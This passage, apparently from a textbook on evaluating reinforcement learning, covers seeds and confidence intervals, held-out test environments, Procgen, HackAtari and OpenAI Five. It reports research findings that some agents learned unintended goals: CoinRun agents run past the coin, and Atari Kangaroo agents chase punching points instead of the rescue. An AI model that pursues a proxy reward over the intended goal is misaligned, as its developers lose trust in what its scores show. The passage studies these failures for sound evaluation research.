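Park and colleagues think their results undermine many comparisons between algorithms. In a typical robotics benchmark, people have already shaped the environment until standard algorithms do reasonably well. A high score shows that an algorithm can learn a task experts have prepared, but not that it could learn a new one without that preparation. Park and colleagues want benchmarks to include unshaped environments, with human-shaped versions for comparison, and to measure everything it takes to get reinforcement learning to work.

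The history of Mountain Car, the task with the weak car in a valley, supports their concern. Patterson and colleagues recount that early versions had no short time limit, and a typical agent needed a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. In 2016, a widely used version added a 200-step limit, which made the task easier for neural networks. When Patterson and colleagues compared different limits, the same algorithm appeared better and more consistent under the short one, partly because the limit caps how badly any episode can go. Someone who knows only the benchmark's name would not notice the change.

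The main argument against unshaped benchmarks is that they may be too hard to be useful. If every algorithm scores zero, researchers cannot tell which is better or whether a new idea is an improvement. Park and colleagues accept that current algorithms will fail on their unshaped tasks, and hope this will push researchers to automate the shaping or improve the algorithms. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They say a benchmark should be neither immediately solvable nor so hard that no progress is possible, and they provide each task at three levels of difficulty.

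The meaning of "unshaped" is also debatable, and removing human choices from an environment does not automatically bring it closer to the target task. Park and colleagues' unshaped version uses a single starting pose, but a real robot has to start from many, so in this respect the unshaped version is the narrower task. The simulator's entire state is hard to learn from, but it also contains information that a real robot lacks. Strictly, an unshaped episode would never end, but Park and colleagues use a time limit.

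Unshaped benchmarks matter most for the claim that a method works on new tasks without people designing anything new for them. Park and colleagues propose testing on both the shaped and unshaped versions of a task. This is the most informative option because the difference between the scores shows how much the algorithm depends on people preparing the task.

### How many seeds are enough

These comparisons mean little if repeating the runs would give different scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) demonstrates this with ten training runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings but different seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount. If one group had been an ablation, researchers would have reported that difference as an effect of the change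 they removed.

A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain an average is. For *n* runs, the usual 95% interval is

average ± t × s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *t* is a multiplier that widens the interval when there are few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and about 1.96 for very many. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average.

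Suppose eight seeds give success rates of 0, 62, 74, 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84%. The average is 67%, with an interval from about 44% to 90%. One failed run accounts for most of that width. The formula also assumes that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which these don't. The *bootstrap* avoids that assumption. It draws eight scores at random from the list, allowing repeats, averages them, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages form the interval. With very few runs, the bootstrap can be badly misleading because it can only reuse the scores it has.

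*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the example, that leaves 74, 76, 78 and 80, which average 77%. The interquartile mean varies less between sets of runs than the ordinary average or the median. It is most useful for combining scores from many tasks, where one very easy or impossible task could otherwise dominate the result.

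In an ablation on a single task, the interquartile mean can hide the effect the researcher is looking for. Removing a shaped reward may leave most runs unharmed but cause one in five to learn nothing, and the interquartile mean would discard those failures. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection. They saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. Plotting every run would show these failures.

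There is no single right number of runs, but the evidence suggests that the usual number is too low:

| Source | Evidence on the number of runs |
|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Five or fewer are common, but comparing median scores on Atari 100k takes about 50 to 100 |
| Patterson and colleagues | Five are almost never enough for strong claims, and 30 can be too few if a small share of runs fail badly |
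| Tomilin and colleagues | Intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that; they use ten |
| Wu | Roughly 10 to 20 as a minimum |
| Reveron-Fonseca | About ten pairs to detect a 10-point difference in final success, but about 100 if each run only gets a yes-or-no verdict |

Thirty runs can be necessary because some failures are rare. On one small task, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. The chance that ten runs include no failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so most researchers who ran ten would conclude that the algorithm was reliable.

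Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number in advance. The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two versions trained with the same seeds, a common approximation is

number of seeds ≈ 7.8 × (s / δ)²

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the difference from seed to seed. If *s* is 11 points, a 10-point difference takes about ten seeds, a 5-point difference takes 38, and a 2-point difference takes more than 230. A small pilot experiment can provide a rough value for *s*.

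Training both versions with the same seeds helps because some of the luck cancels out. If a seed produces difficult starting positions, both versions get them. But using the same seed number does not guarantee this. Patterson and colleagues point out that creating a larger network uses more random numbers, which changes the environment's later random choices. An ablation that changes the observations usually changes the size of the network too. Giving the environment and the agent separate seeds solves this problem.

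Testing many removals also raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of six changes has any effect, and the researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, but each test is then stricter and needs more runs to detect an effect of the same size. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove that a change was useless. If the confidence interval for the loss runs from −4 to 20 points, the change may well have added 15 points.

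Extra seeds also cannot make up for a narrow choice of test environments. Reveron-Fonseca separated the variation between seeds from the variation between maps. When two versions play the same maps, the difficulty of those maps largely cancels out of the comparison. But in a claim about new maps, map difficulty remains a source of uncertainty that only testing on more maps can reduce.

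## Testing in environments the agent has not seen

A swimmer that reaches the far end of its training river with every aid removed may still fail in a river one position longer. A claim that a policy copes with unfamiliar rivers therefore requires testing it in rivers it was not trained in.

### Defining the family and splitting it

The developer first defines the family of environments that the claim covers. For the swimmer, this might be all rivers with 5 to 20 positions in which RIGHT succeeds with probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The developer should also specify how common each kind of river is, because an average over mostly short rivers can hide failures in long ones.

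Next, the developer draws a sample of rivers and splits it into three sets before any tuning. The agent learns in the training set. The developer uses the development set for every design choice, such as the shaped reward, the learning rate and when to stop training. The held-out set stays untouched until the design is final. The developer then runs the finished policy once in the held-out rivers, with learning switched off, and reports the training score, the held-out score and the difference between them, which is the *generalisation gap*.

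Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define the gap more exactly. If Rᵢ is the policy's expected return in environment i, and there are n training environments, then

training score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

generalisation gap = training score − average return over the whole family

Nobody can run a policy in every member of a large family, so the held-out score is only an estimate of the last term. With one attempt in each of 100 held-out rivers and a success rate near 50%, the estimate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

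The gap means little without the two scores. In this invented example, policy B has a much smaller gap than policy A, but only because it learned so little in the first place:

| Policy | Training rivers | Held-out rivers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| B | 40% | 39% | 1 point |

### New samples, new values and new rules

"Unseen" can mean several things, and each supports a different claim:

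| What is new in the test | River example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Training and test rivers both have 5 to 20 positions, but no river is in both sets | The policy works across the family |
| The range of values | Training rivers have at most 20 positions and test rivers have 30 | The policy works somewhat beyond the family, at least in that direction |
| The rules | The test river has a whirlpool that carries the swimmer back to the start | The policy copes with this particular change |

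*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) describes a family of environments by its *context*, the numbers that set its rules and rewards, such as friction or mass. It calls a test out-of-distribution when the set of contexts that can occur in the test differs from the set that can occur in training. This definition includes some tests that are much harder than others. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents trained on simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. They were then tested at 1.0 and 2.0 times the usual values, both of which were new to them. The test at 1.0 required interpolating between the training values, while the test at 2.0 required extrapolating beyond them. A report should therefore give the training and test values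 instead of just calling the test out-of-distribution.

If the rules differ as much as those of a river game and a maze game, it may make no sense to test an existing policy in the new environment, but a developer can still test the training method there. The organisers of a 2020 competition needed new tasks for a similar reason. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), contestants had 16 public games, and the organisers created four more to evaluate the submissions.

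### When the method is fitted to the benchmark

Those four games guarded against a problem that splitting levels does not solve. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) named it *environment overfitting*, which means customising a learning method so closely to the environment used to evaluate it that it does badly in others it was meant for. For example, an agent that starts with the best policy for Mountain Car beats every agent that has to learn one, but its score shows only what the developer already knew.

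Few developers would do this deliberately, but they can partly do it by accident. They choose the state representation, initial values and learning rate, and they can test each choice in a simulator as often as they like. By the time of the official test, they know almost everything about the environment. The result resembles Booth and colleagues' overfit rewards, except that the whole method is fitted to one environment instead of a reward being fitted to one learner.

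Whiteson and colleagues distinguish overfitting to the evaluation from deliberate specialisation. If the aim is to hover one model of helicopter in all likely winds, it is good engineering to tailor the method to that helicopter, but tailoring it to the single wind speed used in the evaluation is overfitting. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to know which family of environments the method was meant for.

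One recommended procedure is to draw new environments from the intended family for each test. In the open version, everyone knows how the environments are generated, but not which ones will come up. In the secret version, developers get only a fixed set of examples, and a third party keeps the generator hidden. The secret version gives more protection when the generator is only a rough guess at real conditions, because developers cannot tailor a method to the guess. But secrecy is hard to maintain for years, so this version suits competitions better than benchmarks.

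An experiment by Whiteson and colleagues shows what tests in a single environment can miss. Some learning methods divide each measurement, such as a car's position, into a fixed number of cells, so the measurement's range must be set in advance. Whiteson and colleagues compared such a method with one that works out the range as it learns. They created varied environments by stretching, shifting or otherwise transforming the measurements in three standard tasks, including Mountain Car. For each method, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 environments and tested the best combination on 100 others. The adaptive method clearly beat a fixed one that had to allow for every possible range, and roughly matched one that was given the right range each time. In the ordinary Mountain Car, a developer can type in the range, so the adaptive method would have had no advantage. Whiteson and colleagues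 acknowledge that they designed the variations to favour it.

Averaging scores from very different environments can be misleading, since a task with large rewards can decide the result. In one experiment that pooled three tasks, the settings with the highest average score did significantly worse than another choice in head-to-head comparisons on the same environments. Counting how often one method beats the other avoids this problem, although it ignores the size of each win.

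### When no policy could pass

An agent can also score poorly on held-out environments because of how the test was designed. Suppose the far prize is worth 10,000 in some rivers and nothing in others, and the swimmer sees only its own position. The best policy is to go RIGHT in the first kind of river and LEFT in the second, but the swimmer cannot tell which kind it is in. If all the training rivers have the large prize and none of the test rivers do, a policy that has learned the training rivers perfectly will fail the test, so its score does not measure how well it learned.

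To rule this out, Irpan and Song propose the *principle of unchanged optimality*, which says that one policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. Changing the background of a game satisfies this condition because the best action stays the same. Changing gravity in a robot simulator may violate it. Many simulated robots observe only the positions and speeds of their joints, and a single observation doesn't reveal how strong gravity is. A policy that chooses its action from that observation alone can't be optimal under both weak and strong gravity when the two require different actions.

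The developer can restore the condition by giving the agent the missing information. The simplest way is to add the strength of gravity to the observations, though a real robot may have no sensor for it. A policy with memory can also infer it from how the robot has been moving, and agents for Atari games often receive the last four frames for a similar reason. Adding the observation and adding memory both belong in the inventory of simplifications.

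In some useful tests, no single policy is best in every environment. An engineer may want one policy that walks acceptably under any gravity, even if policies specialised for each gravity would do better. Such a policy can have the best average performance without being the best under any particular gravity. Evaluators should therefore compare it with the best average a single policy can achieve, and should not count its whole shortfall from the specialised policies as a failure to generalise.

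Even when the condition holds, training may not find a policy that works everywhere. Many policies can be optimal in the training environments, and only some of them will also be optimal in the test environments.

### CoinRun and Procgen

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* (2018) challenged the habit of testing agents on their own training data. It used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many the agent trains on and still have plenty left for testing.

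The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth trained on about two million levels without seeing any of them twice. The researchers then tested each agent on new levels and averaged its results over 10,000 episodes. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000. In a maze task, a large gap remained even with 20,000 training mazes.

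A larger neural network also generalised much better at every number of training levels tested. With 500 training levels, standard techniques against overfitting, such as penalising large network weights or altering the images, helped too, and adding randomness during training helped most. This result doesn't contradict the Indoor-Training Effect, where noise made some games harder to learn, because the CoinRun agents were already good at their training levels and needed to do well on levels they had not seen.

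Procgen extended the idea to 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced it, explains that the generator varies each level's layout and appearance, as well as where and when objects appear. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives the standard protocol as 200 training levels and 25 million steps in easy mode, or 500 levels and 200 million steps in hard mode. It reports that PPO has significant gaps in all 16 games.

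The protocol is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on the levels after those. But a recent study found that the usual scores can be hard to interpret. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games, tested them on 100 others, and measured how well random play did on the same levels. These are the results for five of the games:

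| Game | Random play, held-out levels | Agent, training levels | Agent, held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.11 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap between scores on training levels and new ones, but on new levels the Miner agents scored five times as much as random play, while the Heist agents did no better than random. With longer training and more parallel games, the Heist score rose to 6.94 on the 200 training levels but only to 3.00 on new ones, so all of the measurable improvement was specific to the training levels.

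The scores also depend on how the tester turns the policy into actions. Such a policy gives a probability for each of 15 actions. The tester can draw an action at random according to those probabilities, as in the table, or always take the most probable one. Always taking the most probable action cut the held-out Miner score from 5.93 to 0.60, below random play, but raised the FruitBot score from 22.89 to 25.79. Keshari recommends stating which method was used and reporting the score of random play on both sets of levels.

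Keshari's agents had less training than the standard protocol allows (eight million steps for the results in the table), so their low scores do not show what the best current agents can do. But a gap between two scores is ambiguous in the same way for any agent.

### Running past the coin

A good score on held-out levels doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the end, even on new levels from the same generator.

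*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level by moving the coin elsewhere. Agents trained on the usual levels often ran past the coin to the end. They still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so their skills had carried over to the new levels, but they pursued the wrong goal. This combination is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

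The test satisfies Irpan and Song's condition because the coin is visible and heading for it is the best policy wherever it is. An agent that runs past the coin has therefore not learned the intended task. But the training rewards did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. A developer could train for the intended goal by moving the coin in some of the training levels.

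The same kind of test can show whether an agent on the river is planning or just always going right. To find such tests, a developer can list the simplest rules that would earn full reward in training and look for environments where each rule would fail. The tester should record what the agent does as well as its score. A CoinRun agent scores zero whether it falls into a pit or reaches the end without the coin, so the score alone doesn't show how it failed.

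### Easier versions of Atari games

Unlike CoinRun agents, which train on many levels, Atari agents usually train on a single version of each game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested how Atari agents perform when the game changes. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations, by overwriting values in the console's memory as the game runs. Most variations were meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

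They reason that difficulty may explain a poor score on a harder game, but not on an easier one. They conclude that the agents had learned *shortcuts*, which rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not part of the task.

The main comparison covered ten agents and 32 variations of 17 games, although one agent, C51, was available for only 12 of the games. Six agents learned from the screen image: DQN, its relatives MDQN, C51 and i-DQN, and the policy-learning methods PPO and IMPALA. The other four had help recognising objects. Two received images reduced to the outlines or positions of objects, and two, OC-NN and SCoBots, worked from lists of objects and their properties. Most of the agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames. They then played the original games and the variations without further learning, for 30 episodes each across three seeds.

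Every agent did worse on the variations overall. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert human, the average drop ranged from about 0.2 for SCoBots to about 1.4 for the worst-affected agents. IMPALA dropped by about 0.5 and still averaged above the expert level.

Delfosse and colleagues also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and were then scored on 15 minutes of the original, followed by 15 minutes of the variation. The analysis covers 128 people, excluding those who dropped out, stopped playing or had technical problems. Scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

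The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variation:

| Game and variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's colour changed to red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
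| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 883 → 4,000 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 720 → 108 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |

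### Does a drop on an easier game show a shortcut?

In Pong, there is good evidence that agents use a shortcut, because the researchers removed a specific cue and saw the failure they expected. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a fair guide to the ball's height, and earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use this cue. The variation breaks that link without changing the agent's own task. DQN and PPO went from winning nearly every point to losing most of them.

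Most of the other variations do not isolate a cue in this way. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, an agent that has learned to wait for cars to pass will do well in traffic but may wait forever for a stopped car. Its policy is sensible and worked in every situation the agent had met. The low score shows that the policy does not extend to stationary cars, which is a weaker finding than showing that the agent relied on a shortcut.

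In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach a young kangaroo, but also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents tend to fight rather than rescue. Removing the monkeys makes the rescue safer, but also removes a source of points the agents relied on. The agents then scored zero, which shows that they had not learned to reach the young kangaroo. As with the boat in CoastRunners, the game's scoring is partly at fault, because it rewarded the agents for punching.

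Bank Heist's variation is not clearly easier, because it adds police cars that chase the player from the start. It also raises the reward for robbing a bank, but that only helps a player who can escape. People did slightly worse on it too. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different but not obviously simpler, people lost about 37% of their lead over random play and PPO lost about 98%. PPO adapted much less well than people did, but not to a clearly easier game.

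The comparison with people also has problems. People always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes with the game, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. People also already knew that a red boxer fights like a white one and that a parked car is harmless. An agent that has seen only one colour of boxer has no evidence that colour doesn't matter, and even CoinRun agents trained on thousands of levels did noticeably worse on new ones. The human scores show that the variations are easy for people, but not that they are easy for an agent that starts with no knowledge.

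In Boxing, people scored about −3 on the original game and −1 on the variation, while random play scored between 1 and 2 on both. Delfosse and colleagues measure change by subtracting the random score from each result, then dividing the difference between the two by the size of the original gap from random play. By this measure people improved by about 53%, although they did worse than random play on both versions.

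In Asterix, random play scored 219 on the original and 2,063 on the variation, which suggests that the same play earns more points as Obelix. SCoBots' score rose from 883 to 4,000, a smaller relative increase than random play's. IMPALA's score grew nearly seventyfold, which the difference in scoring alone cannot explain.

Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. The study can therefore show that people handle some changes that agents don't, but not how common those changes are. Some agents improved on other variations. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, for instance, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000.

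Changing the boxer's colour had no effect on SCoBots, which works from a list of objects instead of the image. SCoBots lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of the 15 games, but its scores were already low in several of them, including Kangaroo, where its score started at zero and so could not fall. The list of objects is also a form of help, so it belongs in the inventory. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15 games, but still did better on average than the other image-based agents. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including its network and its way of collecting experience, but did not test them separately.

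The study therefore supports the claim that a high score on one version of a game does not show that an agent can handle small changes to it. Finding out whether a shortcut caused a particular drop in score requires a test like the one in Pong. Training a new agent from scratch on each variation would also help. If it learned faster or scored higher than an agent trained on the original game, the variation would be easier for agents as well as for people. Letting the original agents practise the variation for as long as the human participants did would make the comparison between agents and people fairer.

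### Heating buildings the policy has never controlled

Video games are convenient for these tests because programs can generate as many levels as needed. Programs can also generate simulated buildings, which give agents a more practical task. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,000 buildings in which an agent controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The benchmark has 1,000 buildings of each of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices, and 90% of them are for training.

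The benchmark separates four kinds of change: a new goal in the same building, a new building of the same type, a different set of controls, and a different type of building. A developer can therefore report which changes a policy handles instead of giving one score for generalisation.

Taboga and colleagues tried the second kind of change on 100 test houses, where the aim was to hold a constant temperature in winter. They compared three approaches:

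| Policy | Where it trained | Result on the test houses |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Each of 100 policies trained on one test house | Best, and consistent across houses |
| General policy | A new training house every episode | Clearly worse, with a few failures |
| General policy with building details | The same, but it also received facts such as floor area and year of construction | Better than the other general policy, but clearly worse than the specialists, with a few failures |

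The specialists had trained on the test houses, so their scores indicate what is achievable but are not evidence of generalisation. The benefit of the building details fits Irpan and Song's argument, since two houses at the same temperatures can need different amounts of heating. All three approaches usually kept the temperature near the target, but the few failures may matter more to a building owner than the median, so a report should include the worst results.

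In a second experiment, one policy learned to control four types of building with different sensors and controls. Taboga and colleagues then tested it on 20 unseen buildings of the same types, and it beat a conventional controller in some of them. This is a demanding test because the number of controls varies from building to building. But the test included no unfamiliar types, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform on one, and all the buildings were simulated.

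The split between training and test buildings also limits the claim. Both sets have the same proportion of buildings from each location, so the test covers new buildings in locations the policy was trained on. To claim that a policy works in a new city, a developer would have to exclude every building in some cities from training and test the policy there.

### How information leaks from the test

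The reliability of a held-out test depends on how separate it is from the design process, and researchers can weaken that separation in many ways without training the agent on any test environment.

*Choosing a checkpoint* on the test set is an easy mistake to make. Training saves many versions of a policy, and if researchers report the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, as with the best of many candidate rewards. The development set is meant for this choice. Keshari examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects and found that six report test scores averaged over recent episodes during training. The agents did not learn from those episodes, but the average mixes several versions of the policy, and researchers who watch it may be tempted to stop training when it is high.

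Using the test set to shape the reward or the environment is harder to notice than training on it, because the test results influence the agent only through the developer's design choices. For example, a developer sees the swimmer fail in a held-out river with a strong current, adds a bonus for resisting strong currents, and retrains. The swimmer has still never trained in that river, but the reward now contains information about it.

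Building2Building has two mild cases of this kind. Taboga and colleagues chose the weight of energy use in one of the standard rewards after checking in a small set of test buildings that it caused no absurd behaviour, such as switching the heating off. This choice did not affect the two experiments above, which ignored energy use. The researchers also tuned the conventional controllers on test buildings. That probably made the controllers stronger, so it is unlikely to have made the learned policies look better, but it does make the comparison harder to interpret.

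If held-out levels nearly duplicate training levels, the test can just measure training performance again. Different seeds can produce nearly identical levels when the generator has few options. For example, if rivers differ only in having between 5 and 8 positions, there are just four rivers, however many seeds the developer uses. Before the test, the developer should compare each held-out environment with the most similar training environment and remove the copies. If many close matches remain, the developer can score the close and distant environments separately to see whether the policy depends on the close matches. When environments come in natural groups, such as houses built to the same plan, each group should go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

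Repeated testing gradually leaks information about the test set into the design of agents. Even if each team looks at the test scores only once, later teams build on whatever scored well, which leads to the fitting to benchmarks that Castro warned about. Testing again with a different draw of levels can also change the conclusion. In one of Keshari's comparisons of two networks on Heist, the difference in held-out scores was statistically significant with one draw of levels but not with every draw. A team that kept drawing new levels would probably have got the result it wanted eventually. Fixing the draw and the statistical test in advance prevents this.

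Once a developer has used a held-out environment to make a decision, that environment is part of the development set, and the final test needs new ones. Making replacements takes almost no effort with a level generator, but it can be expensive when the environments involve real buildings or robots. That expense is a good reason to decide at the start how many environments to hold out and who may look at the results.

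## A worked case: OpenAI Five and Dota 2

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport when it defeated OG 2–0 at the video game Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the win demonstrates superhuman performance on a difficult task. They also document their restrictions, rewards and failed ideas in unusual detail, so readers can check how far the evidence supports that claim.

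### The game and the agent

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player picks a *hero* with its own abilities from a pool of 117 before the game, then collects gold to buy items and experience to improve those abilities. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings.

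A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. Five copies of one neural network each control a hero. The network learned with PPO by playing against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. OpenAI (2019) puts the total at about 45,000 years of play in ten months.

### Sorting the changes

Some of the changes applied to both teams. The Register (2019) reported that OG also had to choose from the 17 heroes OpenAI Five could play. The game left out four items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have made the agent more complicated to build.

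Other changes affected only the agent. At every step, it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, whereas a person watches a screen and must click on units to see some of the same information. It picked commands and targets from lists instead of moving a mouse. Scripts decided what to buy, which abilities to improve, which items to keep ready for use, and what to do with the courier, a unit that delivers purchases.

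The table shows which changes still applied in the match against OG:

| Part of the game | During training | Against OG |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 17 of 117 | The same 17, for both teams |
| Items | Four missing | Still missing |
| Purchases, abilities and courier | Scripted, with random variation in purchases and abilities | Scripted for the agent |
| Observations | Data from the game | The same |
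| Heroes' starting strength and gold | Varied at random | Normal |
| Health of the monster Roshan | Random, from zero to full | Normal |
| Lanes | Penalty for leaving an assigned lane | No penalty |
| Reward | Bonuses for progress as well as for winning | Only the result counted |

The first four rows are restrictions or help that stayed in force, and the last four are training aids. The missing heroes and items probably also change the best way to play, since opponents cannot use them to counter a strategy. The match is therefore evidence about a 17-hero version of Dota 2. Much of the agent's skill might carry over to the full game, but the match did not test that.

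Randomising the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable prize, was one of two training aids meant to get the agents out of local optima. Early in training, the agents always lost to Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. With its health randomised, they sometimes met a version they could kill. The observations included Roshan's health, so a single policy could learn to attack a weak Roshan and avoid a strong one.

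In the other local optimum, the agents moved as a group of five down one of the map's three *lanes*, the main paths between the bases, and fought anyone they met. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The developers responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes and penalising it for leaving them.

### What the agent received rewards for

These are the main entries in the reward table:

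| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking Roshan's prize | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
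| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero in the wrong lane |

Berner and colleagues chose what to reward at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments later, so they had less opportunity than most developers to fit the reward to one learner by trial and error. But the reward table contains a lot of human knowledge about how to win, and some of its amounts are surprisingly large. Destroying a barracks earns more than winning the game, and an agent loses 9 points for spending a minute in the wrong lane.

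Three adjustments change these amounts. The first multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Heroes become much stronger during a game and collect rewards faster, so without this adjustment the agent would learn mostly from the late game.

The second makes the rewards *zero-sum*, so one team's gain is the other's loss. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the opposing heroes from each hero's own reward. If a hero gains 100 gold, for a reward of 0.6, each of its five opponents loses 0.12, and the total is zero. The two teams therefore cannot both increase their reward by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

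The third, called *team spirit*, determines how much of a hero's reward goes to its teammates:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ (rho) is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ (tau) is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With a team spirit of 0, the hero keeps everything. With 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06, and with 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is always 1. A low value makes it clearer which of a hero's own actions earned reward, while a high value encourages the hero to help the team. The developers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training.

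None of these adjustments ensures that the policy with the highest return is also the one that wins most often. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policies under certain conditions, but they state that its guarantees do not apply to their reward. For example, with a potential based on the gold a hero holds, losing gold would cancel the reward for gaining it. In OpenAI Five, the hero keeps that reward even if it later loses the gold. A team that is ahead could in principle increase its return by delaying its win to collect more gold.

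The developers also discovered by accident that an agent could get better at winning without earning more shaped reward. While debugging, one of them set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same, which may be why training had not found the improvement. This does not undermine the win against OG, because that match was scored by who won.

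### What the ablations measured

Full-scale training was too expensive to repeat for every change, and Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, without full ablations. The ablations they ran were much smaller and covered only early training, about a week in the main experiments. They measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points higher wins about 80% of games. The version that beat OG was rated 254, but the ablations mostly compared how quickly agents reached ratings between 100 and 175.

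In one ablation, the agent received a reward only for winning or losing. It still reached a rating of 155, far above a hand-written program rated about 100, but it needed much more training than an agent with the shaped reward. The result surprised Berner and colleagues, who had described the extra rewards as important for successful training. Learning could evidently start without shaping, but the experiment cannot show whether an agent trained that way would ever have reached professional level.

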